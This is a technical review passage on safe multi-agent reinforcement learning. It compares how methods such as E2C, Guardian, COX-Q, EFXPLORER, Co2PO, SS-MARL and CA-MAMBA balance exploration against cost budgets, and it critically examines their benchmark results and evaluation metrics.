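Useful joint behaviour may appear only when several agents do something unusual at once. If each agent tries an unusual action in one step in 10, independently of the others, two agents do so together in one step in 100 and four agents in one step in 10,000. If a penalty halves each agent's rate, a single agent tries the action half as often, but four agents try it together in only one step in 160,000, or 16 times less often.

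An agent that deviates alone may also incur the cost without earning the reward. In the rover tasks in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, several simulated vehicles must observe the same point of interest at the same time. A rover that drives there alone earns the team nothing, and when others join it, the risk of collision rises because they are close together.

One agent's exploration can also disrupt its teammates' learning. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, describe how an exploring agent can lead the team into low-reward states. Its partners then learn from the drop in reward as if the joint plan had failed, and fall back on behaviour that is stable for each of them alone. The team can then lose the coordination it had already learnt.

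### Random actions and new situations

Many algorithms encourage exploration by rewarding policy entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an agent's actions are. Policy entropy is 0.69 when two actions are equally likely and 0.06 when their probabilities are 99% and 1%. Observation entropy instead measures how varied and evenly spread the agent's observations are.

A policy with high entropy can explore less than one with low entropy. A robot on a long row of cells that moves left or right with equal probability has the highest possible policy entropy, yet after 80 steps it is typically only about nine cells from where it started. A robot that always moves right has zero policy entropy and visits 80 new cells in the same number of steps.

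Random actions also use up a tight cost budget. If a rover works close to others for 80 steps, and an entropy bonus keeps the probability of a colliding action at 10 per cent per step, the rover can expect 8 collisions. Meeting a budget of 2 would require a probability of 2.5 per cent, but the bonus rewards the policy for staying more random than that. The cost therefore stays over budget and the multiplier keeps rising, which also penalises useful movements near other rovers.

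An agent that seeks new observations can explore without repeatedly taking dangerous actions at random, and it no longer has an incentive to stand still. Seeking new observations does not by itself make exploration safe, since a collision may also be new to the agent.

### E2C: a reward for new observations

Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, add a novelty reward to a version of MAPPO-Lagrangian and call the result E2C. Each agent keeps a record of its observations in an episode. In the rover tasks, the algorithm rounds observations coarsely so that similar ones match, and the reward is:

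> novelty = 1 / (number of times the agent has made this observation)

An observation earns 1 the first time it occurs, 1/2 the second time and 1/3 the third. Over 80 steps, the length of a rover episode, an agent whose observation never changed would earn about 5, while one that saw something new at every step would earn 80. The rover version also multiplies the novelty by the value of the point of interest to steer exploration towards places that matter for the task.

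Exact repeats are rare when observations contain many continuous numbers, so in the other tasks E2C measures novelty as ln(1 + *D*), where *D* is the distance from the current observation to its *k*th nearest neighbour among the earlier ones, with *k* set to 5 or 10.

Aydeniz and colleagues argue that novelty rewards change the size of policy updates but not their direction. This cannot be true in general, because if turning left earns more task reward and turning right earns more novelty reward, a large enough novelty reward reverses the update. In the simulated-robot tasks, they added the novelty reward to the task reward with a weight of 0.3. In three small navigation games, they report that novelty rewards alone were enough to produce safe, cooperative behaviour. If those agents trained without the task reward, the comparison with other methods reflects a difference in objective as well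 as in exploration.

E2C has two versions. One gives each agent its own budget, multiplier and cost critic, and the critic uses only local information. The other gives the whole team a single budget, multiplier and joint cost critic. For a fair comparison, each agent's budget is the team budget divided by the number of agents. The joint critic usually gives better estimates, but its input grows with the size of the team.

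To support the team version, Aydeniz and colleagues extend MACPO's cost bound to shared costs. As in MACPO, the bound limits the rise in cost to *L*_C, the estimated effect of one agent's policy change, plus ν_C times the sum of all agents' largest KL divergences. But ν_C now depends on the joint action's cost advantage. This closes only part of the gap in MACPO's lemma, because *L*_C still leaves out the other agents' changes.

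If a team of two robots incurs a cost of 1 whenever the second robot takes a risky action, and the discount factor is 0.9 as in the experiments, then raising the probability of that action from 50 to 51 per cent raises the expected cost from 5 to 5.1. When *L*_C is calculated for the first robot, whose policy has not changed, it is zero. With ν_C at 180 and a KL divergence of about 0.0002, the bound then permits a rise of only 0.036, less than the actual rise of 0.1. The experiments do not depend on the bound, since E2C uses multipliers and PPO's clipping instead.

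### What E2C achieved

Aydeniz and colleagues ran each method 10 times. In tasks with 6, 8 or 10 rovers, where three or four had to observe a point together, E2C earned about as much reward as unconstrained MAPPO at roughly half the cost. The version with a team budget did better than the one with individual budgets as the number of rovers grew.

Any working multiplier should reduce cost compared with training that ignores cost, so the halving does not show what the novelty reward contributed. A test with six rovers is more informative, because all its methods were constrained and used individual budgets. When two rovers had to meet at each point and the cost threshold was only 2, the method with policy entropy earned the lowest reward, as its multipliers kept growing. The method without any entropy bonus had a slightly lower cost than E2C but earned much less reward. With four rovers per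 point and looser thresholds, both of these methods learnt something, at comparable costs, but E2C still earned more reward. The novelty reward therefore improved task performance, though it made behaviour slightly less safe under the tightest limit.

The three navigation games put three cooperating agents against an adversary that was also learning. In one, where the agents have to reach a landmark before the adversary, all the constrained methods eventually performed about equally well, but E2C with a team budget reached that level in roughly half the steps the constrained baselines needed. In another, the agents have to push past the adversary to a landmark, and in the third they have to catch the adversary. In these two games, agents trained with the constrained baselines stayed still early in training to avoid collisions and ended up failing the task. E2C learnt to earn high rewards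 at low cost with either kind of budget.

In the last two tasks, pairs of agents controlled the joints of the Ant and the HalfCheetah, with budgets of 5 and 20. E2C had higher returns and lower costs than the constrained baselines in both.

All these returns and costs are shown only as curves, with no table of final values, so the sizes of the differences are approximate. Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2025) include a single graph, covering two navigation games, in *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints*, the short AAMAS conference version. Their main result is a reduction in unsafe behaviour of "up to 50%", which is a best case, not an average.

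### Can a hard limit free exploration?

A hard limit should arguably help agents explore. On a fenced test track, a learner driver can try anything because the fence prevents the worst outcomes. With a soft constraint, experimenting can incur a penalty that reduces the agent's reward.

*Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a single-agent method on this idea. The learner can propose any action, and a filter replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. The learner's objective has no cost term or multiplier, but it includes a bonus for policy entropy. Unlike Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' critics, Guardian's critic estimates future return using only permitted actions, so its estimates account for the filter.

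Cai and colleagues tested the method on Atari video games, starting from recorded play. It visited more states, and visited them more evenly, than three other safety methods, and came close to an agent with no safety mechanism. These exploration results are in graphs. The scores are in a table, part of which reads:

| Game | No safety mechanism | Lagrange multiplier | Learned shield | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
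| Seaquest | 1,894 | 2,450 | 2,760 | 3,062 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,124 | 3,946 | 3,851 | 4,686 |
| Bank Heist | 473 | 846 | 937 | 1,346 |

The agent without a safety mechanism explored the most but had the lowest score of these four, so wide exploration alone was not enough for a high score. Many of the extra states it saw may have resulted from bad moves. The size of Guardian's advantage is uncertain because the same method scores 7,245 on Seaquest in the paper's main comparison, which suggests that the settings differed.

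Guardian's guarantee should be interpreted cautiously. In a test that replayed dangerous situations, Guardian lasted a median of 9,634 steps before its first violation, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative. A filter whose rule covered every violation would have prevented them all, so either the rule missed some or the test ran the learned policy without the filter.

The freedom to explore depends on someone supplying a correct list of permitted actions for every state. It also shrinks when agents have to apply separate rules. At the junction, for example, the car that is never allowed to enter cannot explore what happens when it goes first.

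A hard limit has a very different effect when nothing keeps the agent inside the permitted set. HASARD includes hard-constraint versions of its tasks, such as Volcanic Venture, where the agent jumps between platforms to collect items. Touching lava normally removes one health point per step and the episode continues, but in the hard version the first contact ends the episode. Lava covers 60 per cent of the floor even on the easiest level, so an agent early in training is likely to see little of the map before it has to start again. Guardian blocks the forbidden step, whereas HASARD allows it and then ends the episode, so the agent loses the experience it would have gained from the rest. With ordinary budgets, Tomilin and colleagues found that tightening the limit for an agent with a Lagrange multiplier lowered its reward, in some tasks by much more or less than the change in the limit would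 suggest.

### Spending a cost budget on exploration

A method can also decide how far to explore from how much of the budget is left. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, do this for a single agent with an algorithm called COX-Q. It shifts the agent's action towards one that might earn more than the current estimate, but limits the shift:

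> shift = the smaller of: full shift, and remaining budget / rate at which the predicted cost rises

Suppose the budget is 10 and the predicted cost is 8. If a full shift would add 4, the agent makes half the shift. If the predicted cost already exceeds the budget, the agent makes no shift that would raise it, but may make one that lowers it.

The driving tests compared COX-Q with ORAC, which explores optimistically without limiting the exploration cost, and CAL, which estimates cost conservatively and does not explore optimistically. Each method had one training run of 512,000 steps per scenario. A timeout means the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds.

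| Scenario | Method | Unsafe events in training | Collisions in 2,000 tests | Timeouts in 2,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | CAL | 1,544 | 186 | 1 |
| Overtaking | ORAC | 3,215 | 97 | 887 |
| Overtaking | COX-Q | 1,665 | 99 | 0 |
| Intersection | CAL | 739 | 23 | 1 |
| Intersection | ORAC | 3,589 | 18 | 12 |
| Intersection | COX-Q | 1,123 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | CAL | 1,675 | 36 | 17 |
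| T-junction | ORAC | 3,837 | 28 | 86 |
| T-junction | COX-Q | 1,794 | 21 | 5 |

COX-Q had 7 to 52 per cent more unsafe events than CAL during training, but 42 to 48 per cent fewer collisions afterwards. Some of that gain may come from its critics, which differ from CAL's. ORAC used the same kind of critics as COX-Q in this test, so comparing those two gives better evidence about exploration. ORAC's unlimited exploration led to about two to three times as many unsafe events in training. Its driver still failed to finish overtaking in 44 per cent of tests, so more exploration does not reliably prevent overcaution.

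The limit on the shift is only as reliable as the cost estimate. In navigation tasks where costs were rare, the critics underestimated them early on, COX-Q exceeded its budget during training, and changing the exploration rule made little difference. If every agent in a team used the rule separately, they could all use up the same remaining budget, like the six agents that each checked MACPO's limit alone.

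### Exploration as the objective

Son and colleagues reverse the usual roles. Their algorithm, EFXPLORER, makes exploration the objective and task performance the constraint:

> maximise total novelty subject to: *J*(new policy) ≥ *J*(reference policy)

The reference can be the previous policy. The novelty of an agent's state at each step is the estimated travel time to it from the nearest state the agent has already visited in the episode. Two points on opposite sides of a wall may be close in metres but many steps apart, so reaching the far side counts as new.

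EFXPLORER solves this problem in the epigraph form, as Def-MARL does, with an exploration budget *z* for each agent. Here the budget is an amount of novelty to reach, not a cost to stay below. For each sampled action, the algorithm compares the task advantage with the novelty surplus, which is the novelty the agent can still expect minus what remains of *z*. The update then works on whichever is smaller:

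| Task advantage | Novelty surplus | The update improves |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | Task return |
| 3 | 0.5 | Novelty |
| −1 | −2 | Novelty |

After each round, the algorithm picks the most novel episode among those whose task return beat a running reference, and moves the budgets part of the way towards that episode. If no episode qualifies, the budgets stay the same.

The last row of the table shows that an update can favour novelty even when the action harms the task. Son and colleagues prove that the return cannot fall if the policy uses only joint actions with a task advantage of zero or more, but they acknowledge that enforcing this in every state is intractable. The rule also has no explicit weight to tune, but because it compares task reward with novelty directly, measuring novelty on a scale ten times larger could change which of the two the update optimises.

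The EFXPLORER experiments used five random seeds per task. In one task, four agents on each side of a narrow corridor have to swap sides. Heading straight for the goal jams the entrance, so the agents have to discover detours that temporarily reduce their reward. Adding novelty to the task reward worked well here with a weight of 0.1 but worse with 0.02 or 1. A Lagrangian version needed a high starting multiplier on the task constraint to keep coordination from collapsing. Across the tasks, EFXPLORER was consistently competitive without this tuning. Fixing its budget at zero stopped exploration, while fixing it at a high value destabilised the team.

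In another of their tests relevant to E2C, novelty rewards based on each agent's own state worked better than those based on its observations, which also change when teammates move. An agent rewarded for new observations can collect some of that reward by watching its teammates.

None of these tasks has a safety cost. In the corridor, collisions matter because they delay the team, and the constraint protects only the task return. If collisions did not affect the reward, agents could explore by crashing into each other as long as their return stayed high enough. Son and colleagues leave combining exploration and safety constraints in one framework to future work.

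## Safety and task return in benchmark comparisons

Published comparisons usually reduce a training run to a few numbers, and the choice of numbers can decide which algorithm looks best. Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, use four common ones. During training they repeatedly save the current policy, called a checkpoint, and run it in separate test episodes. Here is an invented run with a cost budget of 25:

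| Training steps | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 400 | 5 |
| 1 million | 1,200 | 80 |
| 2 million | 1,500 | 24 |
| 3 million | 1,450 | 30 |

The final cost is 30, so the finished policy exceeds the limit of 25. The peak cost, the highest average cost at any checkpoint, is 80. The feasible return, the best average return among checkpoints whose average cost is within the limit, is 1,500. The violation rate, the share of test episodes whose cost exceeds the limit, cannot be calculated from averages.

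Final cost depends on when training stops. This run would have met its budget if it had stopped a million steps earlier. Peak cost shows how bad the worst checkpoint was, but not how long costs stayed high. A violation rate counts a cost of 26 the same as a cost of 800, and it means little unless the reader knows which episodes it covers.

Of the four measures, feasible return omits the most information about a run. A run that was over budget for nearly all of its training can still score well if it produced one good checkpoint. If the checkpoint is selected and scored on the same test episodes, luck inflates the result. The selected policy only has to meet the budget on average, so single episodes can exceed it. None of the four measures counts the unsafe steps agents take while learning, because the test episodes use the policy without random exploration.

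*SafeDiSTL* uses a stricter measure, safe return, which sets the return of every unsafe episode to zero. In its navigation task, MAPPO, which ignores cost, has the highest ordinary return at 130, ahead of MAPPO-Lagrangian at 114 and MACPO at 90. Their safe returns are 1.5, 70 and 29, respectively.

### The velocity and navigation tasks

Patel and Truong's seven tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated environments that Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Safety-Gymnasium* together with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. Four are velocity tasks, in which the agents jointly control the Ant or the HalfCheetah and receive more reward for making it run faster. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) use three of the same tasks in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* and explain that all the agents incur a cost whenever the robot exceeds a speed limit.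 The cost is 1 per step and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a budget of 25 allows the robot to exceed the limit 2.5 per cent of the time.

The agents in the velocity tasks are parts of one body, so these tasks test joint control of speed, not whether separate robots can avoid one another. The other three tasks, called MultiGoal, come closer to testing that, since their agents navigate to goals in a shared space and can incur costs by touching hazards.

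Patel and Truong's formal constraint applies to discounted cost, with a discount factor of 0.96. With costs of at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 25, so no policy could break the constraint as written. Their tables use undiscounted totals, which can reach 1,000.

### Co2PO: warnings before danger

Co2PO adds communication to a Lagrangian method. At each step, a network uses each agent's own observation to estimate the probability that the agent will incur a cost within the next few steps. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the agent writes a message to a shared blackboard. The message contains a summary of the agent's state, a learned description of what it intends to do, a signal for whether it will yield, and the estimated probability. Each of the other agents reads up to three messages, from the senders whose states are most similar to its own, and then acts.

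The threshold adjusts automatically so that agents write to the blackboard about 5 per cent of the time. If they have recently written 25 per cent of the time, the threshold rises by 0.05 × (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.01. The agents still need the blackboard after training, whereas agents trained with MACPO or MAPPO-Lagrangian act without messages.

Patel and Truong trained each method for 3 million steps with three random seeds. The table shows their results averaged over the four velocity tasks, except for violation rates, which are given as ranges across the tasks. HAPPO, like MAPPO, ignores cost.

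| Method | Final return | Feasible return | Final cost | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAPPO | 2,534 | 1,023 | 536 | 54–82% |
| MAPPO | 2,330 | 866 | 525 | 50–76% |
| MACPO | 663 | 738 | 6.9 | 0–1% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,482 | 1,593 | 1.5 | 0% |
| Co2PO | 1,621 | 1,709 | 12.3 | 29–45% |

Co2PO's feasible return was about 7 per cent higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's, with gains between 6.5 and 7.9 per cent in the individual tasks. Co2PO used about half its budget at the end of training, while MAPPO-Lagrangian used 6 per cent. Safety still reduced task return. Compared with the unconstrained HAPPO, Co2PO reached 64 per cent of the final return, MAPPO-Lagrangian 58 per cent and MACPO 26 per cent.

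MAPPO has a higher feasible return than MACPO even though its final cost is 21 times the budget. This is because feasible return counts checkpoints from early in training, when MAPPO's robots were still slow enough to stay within the speed limit. MACPO also finished just over budget in the six-agent HalfCheetah task, with a cost of 25.3, which its average final cost does not show.

### How a policy within budget can have a 45 per cent violation rate

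Co2PO reports the final cost for the last checkpoint, but its violation rate appears to cover test episodes from throughout training. Patel and Truong do not state this directly, but one of MAPPO's results shows that the rate cannot describe only the final policy. In the six-agent HalfCheetah task, MAPPO had a final cost of 806 and a violation rate of 76 per cent. If only 76 per cent of the final policy's episodes had exceeded 25, the average cost could have been at most 0.76 × 1,000 + 0.24 × 25 = 766, even if all of those episodes had reached the maximum cost of 1,000.

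Co2PO's policies were over budget for much of training but were within it by the end. The paper doesn't report a separate violation rate for the finished policies. An average cost of 12.3 could mean that one episode in ten cost 123 and the rest cost nothing.

Patel and Truong describe the violations as confined to early training, but the "time-to-feasible" column in their results suggests that they lasted longer. The term, which the paper does not define, seems to mean the point after which a method stayed within budget, since MAPPO has no value even though its early checkpoints were within budget. For MAPPO-Lagrangian, the value is 16,000 steps in every velocity task, which is apparently the first checkpoint. For Co2PO, it ranges from 1.6 million to 2.8 million of the 3 million steps.

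How far Co2PO exceeded the budget is uncertain. The main text gives an average peak cost of 231, but the appendix lists peak costs between 126 and 154 for the four tasks, which cannot average 231. The two sets of figures also differ for every other method. In both sets, Co2PO's peak costs were at least five times the budget.

### Did more exploration cause the higher return?

Patel and Truong argue that tolerating violations early lets agents learn faster and reach better safe policies. Over the first million steps, Co2PO's average return was 1,221, compared with 881 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. This lead shrank from 39 per cent to 9 per cent by the end of training, so the early violations were associated more with faster learning than with a much better final policy.

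The settings also differed. Co2PO's policy networks had a learning rate of 0.0005, more than five times MAPPO-Lagrangian's 0.00009. Co2PO's multiplier started at 0.1 instead of 0.78, and a given violation changed it 50 times as much. Patel and Truong kept SafePO's standard settings for the established methods where they could, to avoid retuning them unfairly. But MAPPO-Lagrangian's multiplier was again close to a fixed penalty, which may explain much of its caution. Even 1,000 updates with no cost would lower the multiplier by only 0.25.

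A version of Co2PO without the blackboard kept the faster learning rate and the low starting multiplier, yet its feasible returns were almost the same as MAPPO-Lagrangian's, at 1,907 against 1,904 in the two-agent HalfCheetah task and 1,365 against 1,374 in the four-agent Ant task. With the blackboard, Co2PO reached 2,054 and 1,468. The gain therefore did not come from the different settings alone, and probably came from the blackboard messages. The paper lists no peak costs for the version without the blackboard, so it is unclear whether the violations also contributed.

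Communicating more often also lowered feasible return, which fell to 1,915 and 1,284 when agents wrote at every step. When Co2PO was not trained on which situations lead to danger, its feasible return in the Ant task fell to 566 and its final cost rose to 28.2, above the budget.

The MultiGoal results fit the exploration argument less well:

| Method | Level 0 return | Level 1 return | Level 1 cost | Level 2 return | Level 2 cost |
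|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAPPO | 10 | 8.84 | 47.4 | 3.72 | 86.6 |
| MAPPO | 2.44 | 1.66 | 78.2 | 1.60 | 83.5 |
| MACPO | 0.14 | −0.12 | 76.5 | −0.07 | 59.4 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 6.08 | 1.93 | 56.3 | 1.17 | 76.3 |
| Co2PO | 8.13 | 2.59 | 78.8 | 1.11 | 71.3 |

At level 0, every method's final cost was zero, so Co2PO's higher final return than MAPPO-Lagrangian reflects better navigation and is not evidence about constraints. At levels 1 and 2, no method met the cost budget at any checkpoint, and HAPPO had the highest final return. At level 1 it also had the lowest final cost, although nothing in its training discouraged cost. One possible reason is that agents have to steer well both to reach goals and to avoid hazards, so a penalty that slows learning can leave them worse at both. At level 2, however, HAPPO had the highest final cost.

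### SS-MARL: constrained updates against penalties

*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) tested constrained updates on separate agents that can collide. Its method, SS-MARL, combines updates like MACPO's with a graph neural network that processes messages from any number of nearby agents and obstacles. It also extends MACPO's recovery step to several costs. The step gives no weight to constraints that hold and more weight to those further over their limits. If one cost is 2 over its limit and another is 1 over, the first gets e²/(e² + e) = 73 per cent of the weight and the second gets 27 per cent. The proof that the limits hold relies on MACPO's cost bound, so it has the same gap.

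Each agent had to reach its own goal, with a limit of one collision per agent per episode. The table gives averages over 100 test episodes for the versions whose agents share one policy network. Du and colleagues appear to report costs for the whole team, so the limits are 3, 6 and 9 for teams of three, six and nine agents. An episode succeeds when every agent reaches its goal.

| Method | 3 agents: cost | 3 agents: success | 6 agents: cost | 6 agents: success | 9 agents: cost | 9 agents: success |
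|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL | 2.06 | 100% | 4.11 | 93% | 7.00 | 3% |
| InforMARL | 3.93 | 98% | 11.65 | 52% | 14.03 | 0% |
| MAPPO with a collision penalty | 10.42 | 96% | 13.87 | 6% | 38.06 | 0% |
| MACPO | 7.72 | 87% | 23.52 | 0% | 38.20 | 0% |

InforMARL is the most useful comparison for SS-MARL because both use a graph neural network and have the same sensing range, but InforMARL discourages collisions with a fixed penalty. SS-MARL was safer and more successful. InforMARL learnt slightly faster, which Du and colleagues attribute to SS-MARL's recovery steps, which lower cost without optimising reward. They report that a larger penalty did not make InforMARL or MAPPO safer and stopped both from learning the task.

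MACPO did not clearly outperform MAPPO trained with a fixed penalty. With three agents, MACPO had fewer collisions but a lower success rate, and with six it had more collisions and never succeeded. Both methods had information about the whole environment but no graph network. The experiment left out MAPPO-Lagrangian, Gu and colleagues' other algorithm, so it cannot show which of their two algorithms is better.

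A smaller test with two agents varied only the limit. With a limit of 1 instead of 6, the agents took longer, safer routes and their reward rose more slowly during training, so a stricter limit did reduce task performance within a single method.

SS-MARL's policy, trained with three agents, also reached a success rate above 90 per cent with 96 agents in episodes twice as long. Agents averaged fewer than five collisions each, which is a weaker standard than the limit of one used in training. Du and colleagues also used policies trained in simulation to drive teams of three and six small wheeled vehicles. No vehicles collided, but the researchers describe only one such task for each team size.

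### Does MAPPO-Lagrangian usually beat MACPO?

Shmueli and Shperberg ran both algorithms on three of the velocity tasks with the same budget of 25. In the table, their results are those at 1 million and 10 million steps, while the results at 3 million are Patel and Truong's:

| Task | Steps | MACPO: return | MACPO: cost | MAPPO-Lagrangian: return | MAPPO-Lagrangian: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
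| Ant, two agents | 1 million | 268 | 0.2 | 439 | 0.1 |
| Ant, two agents | 3 million | 378 | 0.5 | 1,038 | 1.4 |
| Ant, two agents | 10 million | 798 | 10.5 | 1,580 | 1.4 |
| Ant, four agents | 1 million | 374 | 0.3 | 562 | 0.3 |
| Ant, four agents | 3 million | 459 | 1.5 | 1,253 | 1.5 |
| Ant, four agents | 10 million | 1,287 | 23.6 | 1,866 | 0.1 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | 1 million | 207 | 0.0 | 791 | 0.2 |
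| HalfCheetah, two agents | 3 million | 657 | 0.5 | 1,882 | 1.1 |

MAPPO-Lagrangian had the higher return in every row. The low costs at 1 million steps are weak evidence of safety because, according to Shmueli and Shperberg, the policies had not yet learnt to move. As MACPO's robots sped up, their costs rose towards the budget, while MAPPO-Lagrangian's stayed low. MAPPO-Lagrangian also ranked above MACPO in Shmueli and Shperberg's tests on StarCraft battles, where the cost was mainly the number of units lost. After 5 million steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian met 8 of the 12 limits that allowed some losses, and MACPO met 5.

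MACPO sometimes earns a higher return than MAPPO-Lagrangian. Ji and colleagues found in 2023 that it did so in both HalfCheetah tasks. With two agents, MACPO earned 49 per cent of MAPPO's return and MAPPO-Lagrangian 35 per cent; with six, the figures were 36 and 28 per cent. MAPPO-Lagrangian earned more in four of the other five velocity tasks in their table, and the two tied in the fifth. MACPO exceeded the cost limit in four of the seven tasks, including the two-agent HalfCheetah, while MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed within it in all seven. MACPO also did slightly better in the traffic task in *SafeDiSTL*.

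Both 2026 papers that used the velocity tasks also used SafePO's code, so a weakness in its version of MACPO would affect both. Patel and Truong list a "safety gamma" of 0.09 for MACPO. If this is the discount factor for costs, as the name suggests, a cost two steps ahead counts for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one. When evaluating an acceleration, MACPO would then give almost no weight to speeding that results several steps later.

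### Learning in a simulator, and the price of cost

CA-MAMBA, Shmueli and Shperberg's own method, offers another way to learn quickly. It trains a network to predict the agents' observations, rewards and costs, then trains the policies mostly on short episodes that this network generates. In the two settings where the researchers measured the gap under a learned multiplier, the predicted costs were about a third lower than the real ones. CA-MAMBA therefore updates its multiplier from the costs of real episodes.

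After 1 million real steps, CA-MAMBA earned 1,836 in the two-agent Ant task, 1,574 in the four-agent Ant task and 2,527 in the HalfCheetah task, with average costs within the budget of 25. These returns are higher than those of Co2PO's best feasible checkpoints after up to 3 million steps (1,418, 1,468 and 2,054), although the papers measured returns differently. In the four-agent Ant task, CA-MAMBA's average cost did not exceed 0.5 at any reported checkpoint, so agents can learn to earn a high return without a long period of heavy violations. In the two-agent Ant task, its average cost reached 83 before falling back.

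CA-MAMBA's agents did not always need to exchange messages. Without messages, their return in the four-agent Ant task was 1,657, slightly higher than with them. In the HalfCheetah task, the return without messages fell to 982, with large differences between runs.

Shmueli and Shperberg also varied the weight on cost in a StarCraft battle between two groups of eight soldiers. The limit was zero casualties, and the cost included the survivors if time ran out with enemies still alive:

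| Weight on cost | Average cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Learned, reaching 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

A moderate weight improved both safety and task performance, because soldiers who survive can keep fighting. At a weight of 5, the agents avoided combat until time ran out, which gave them the maximum cost and no victories. A PID-controlled multiplier, with gains chosen for the simulated robots, failed in the same way after its proportional term pushed the weight above 8 within 600 steps.

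A fixed penalty weight of 1 also did well in the HalfCheetah task with a tight budget of 5, where all six runs ended within the budget. The learned multiplier achieved about the same return, but its cost was 3.6 times the budget because the multiplier rose too slowly. With ten times the learning rate it also met the budget, but its return was 25 per cent lower. A well-chosen fixed penalty can therefore match or beat an adaptive one, but at a budget of 25 the same weight lost 10 to 25 per cent of the return.

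### Beyond simulated bodies

Most of these comparisons involve simulated robots or vehicles, with two to nine agents in training and often only three runs per setting. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) instead studies agents that defend a computer network, where the constraint is on the downtime that their own actions cause. Unconstrained MAPPO caused 316 units of downtime per episode, against a budget of 50. It had learnt to restore machines and block traffic too readily, since both actions suppress an attacker in the short term. A simple set of hand-written rules caused 117 units, still more than twice the budget, and earned the lowest return.

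None of these experiments tests teams of agents built on large language models. Such agents may act through text and software tools, so a designer would first have to decide what counts as a cost and how to measure it at each step. The rankings of MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and Co2PO on simulated robots are not evidence of how the same constraints would work for these teams.
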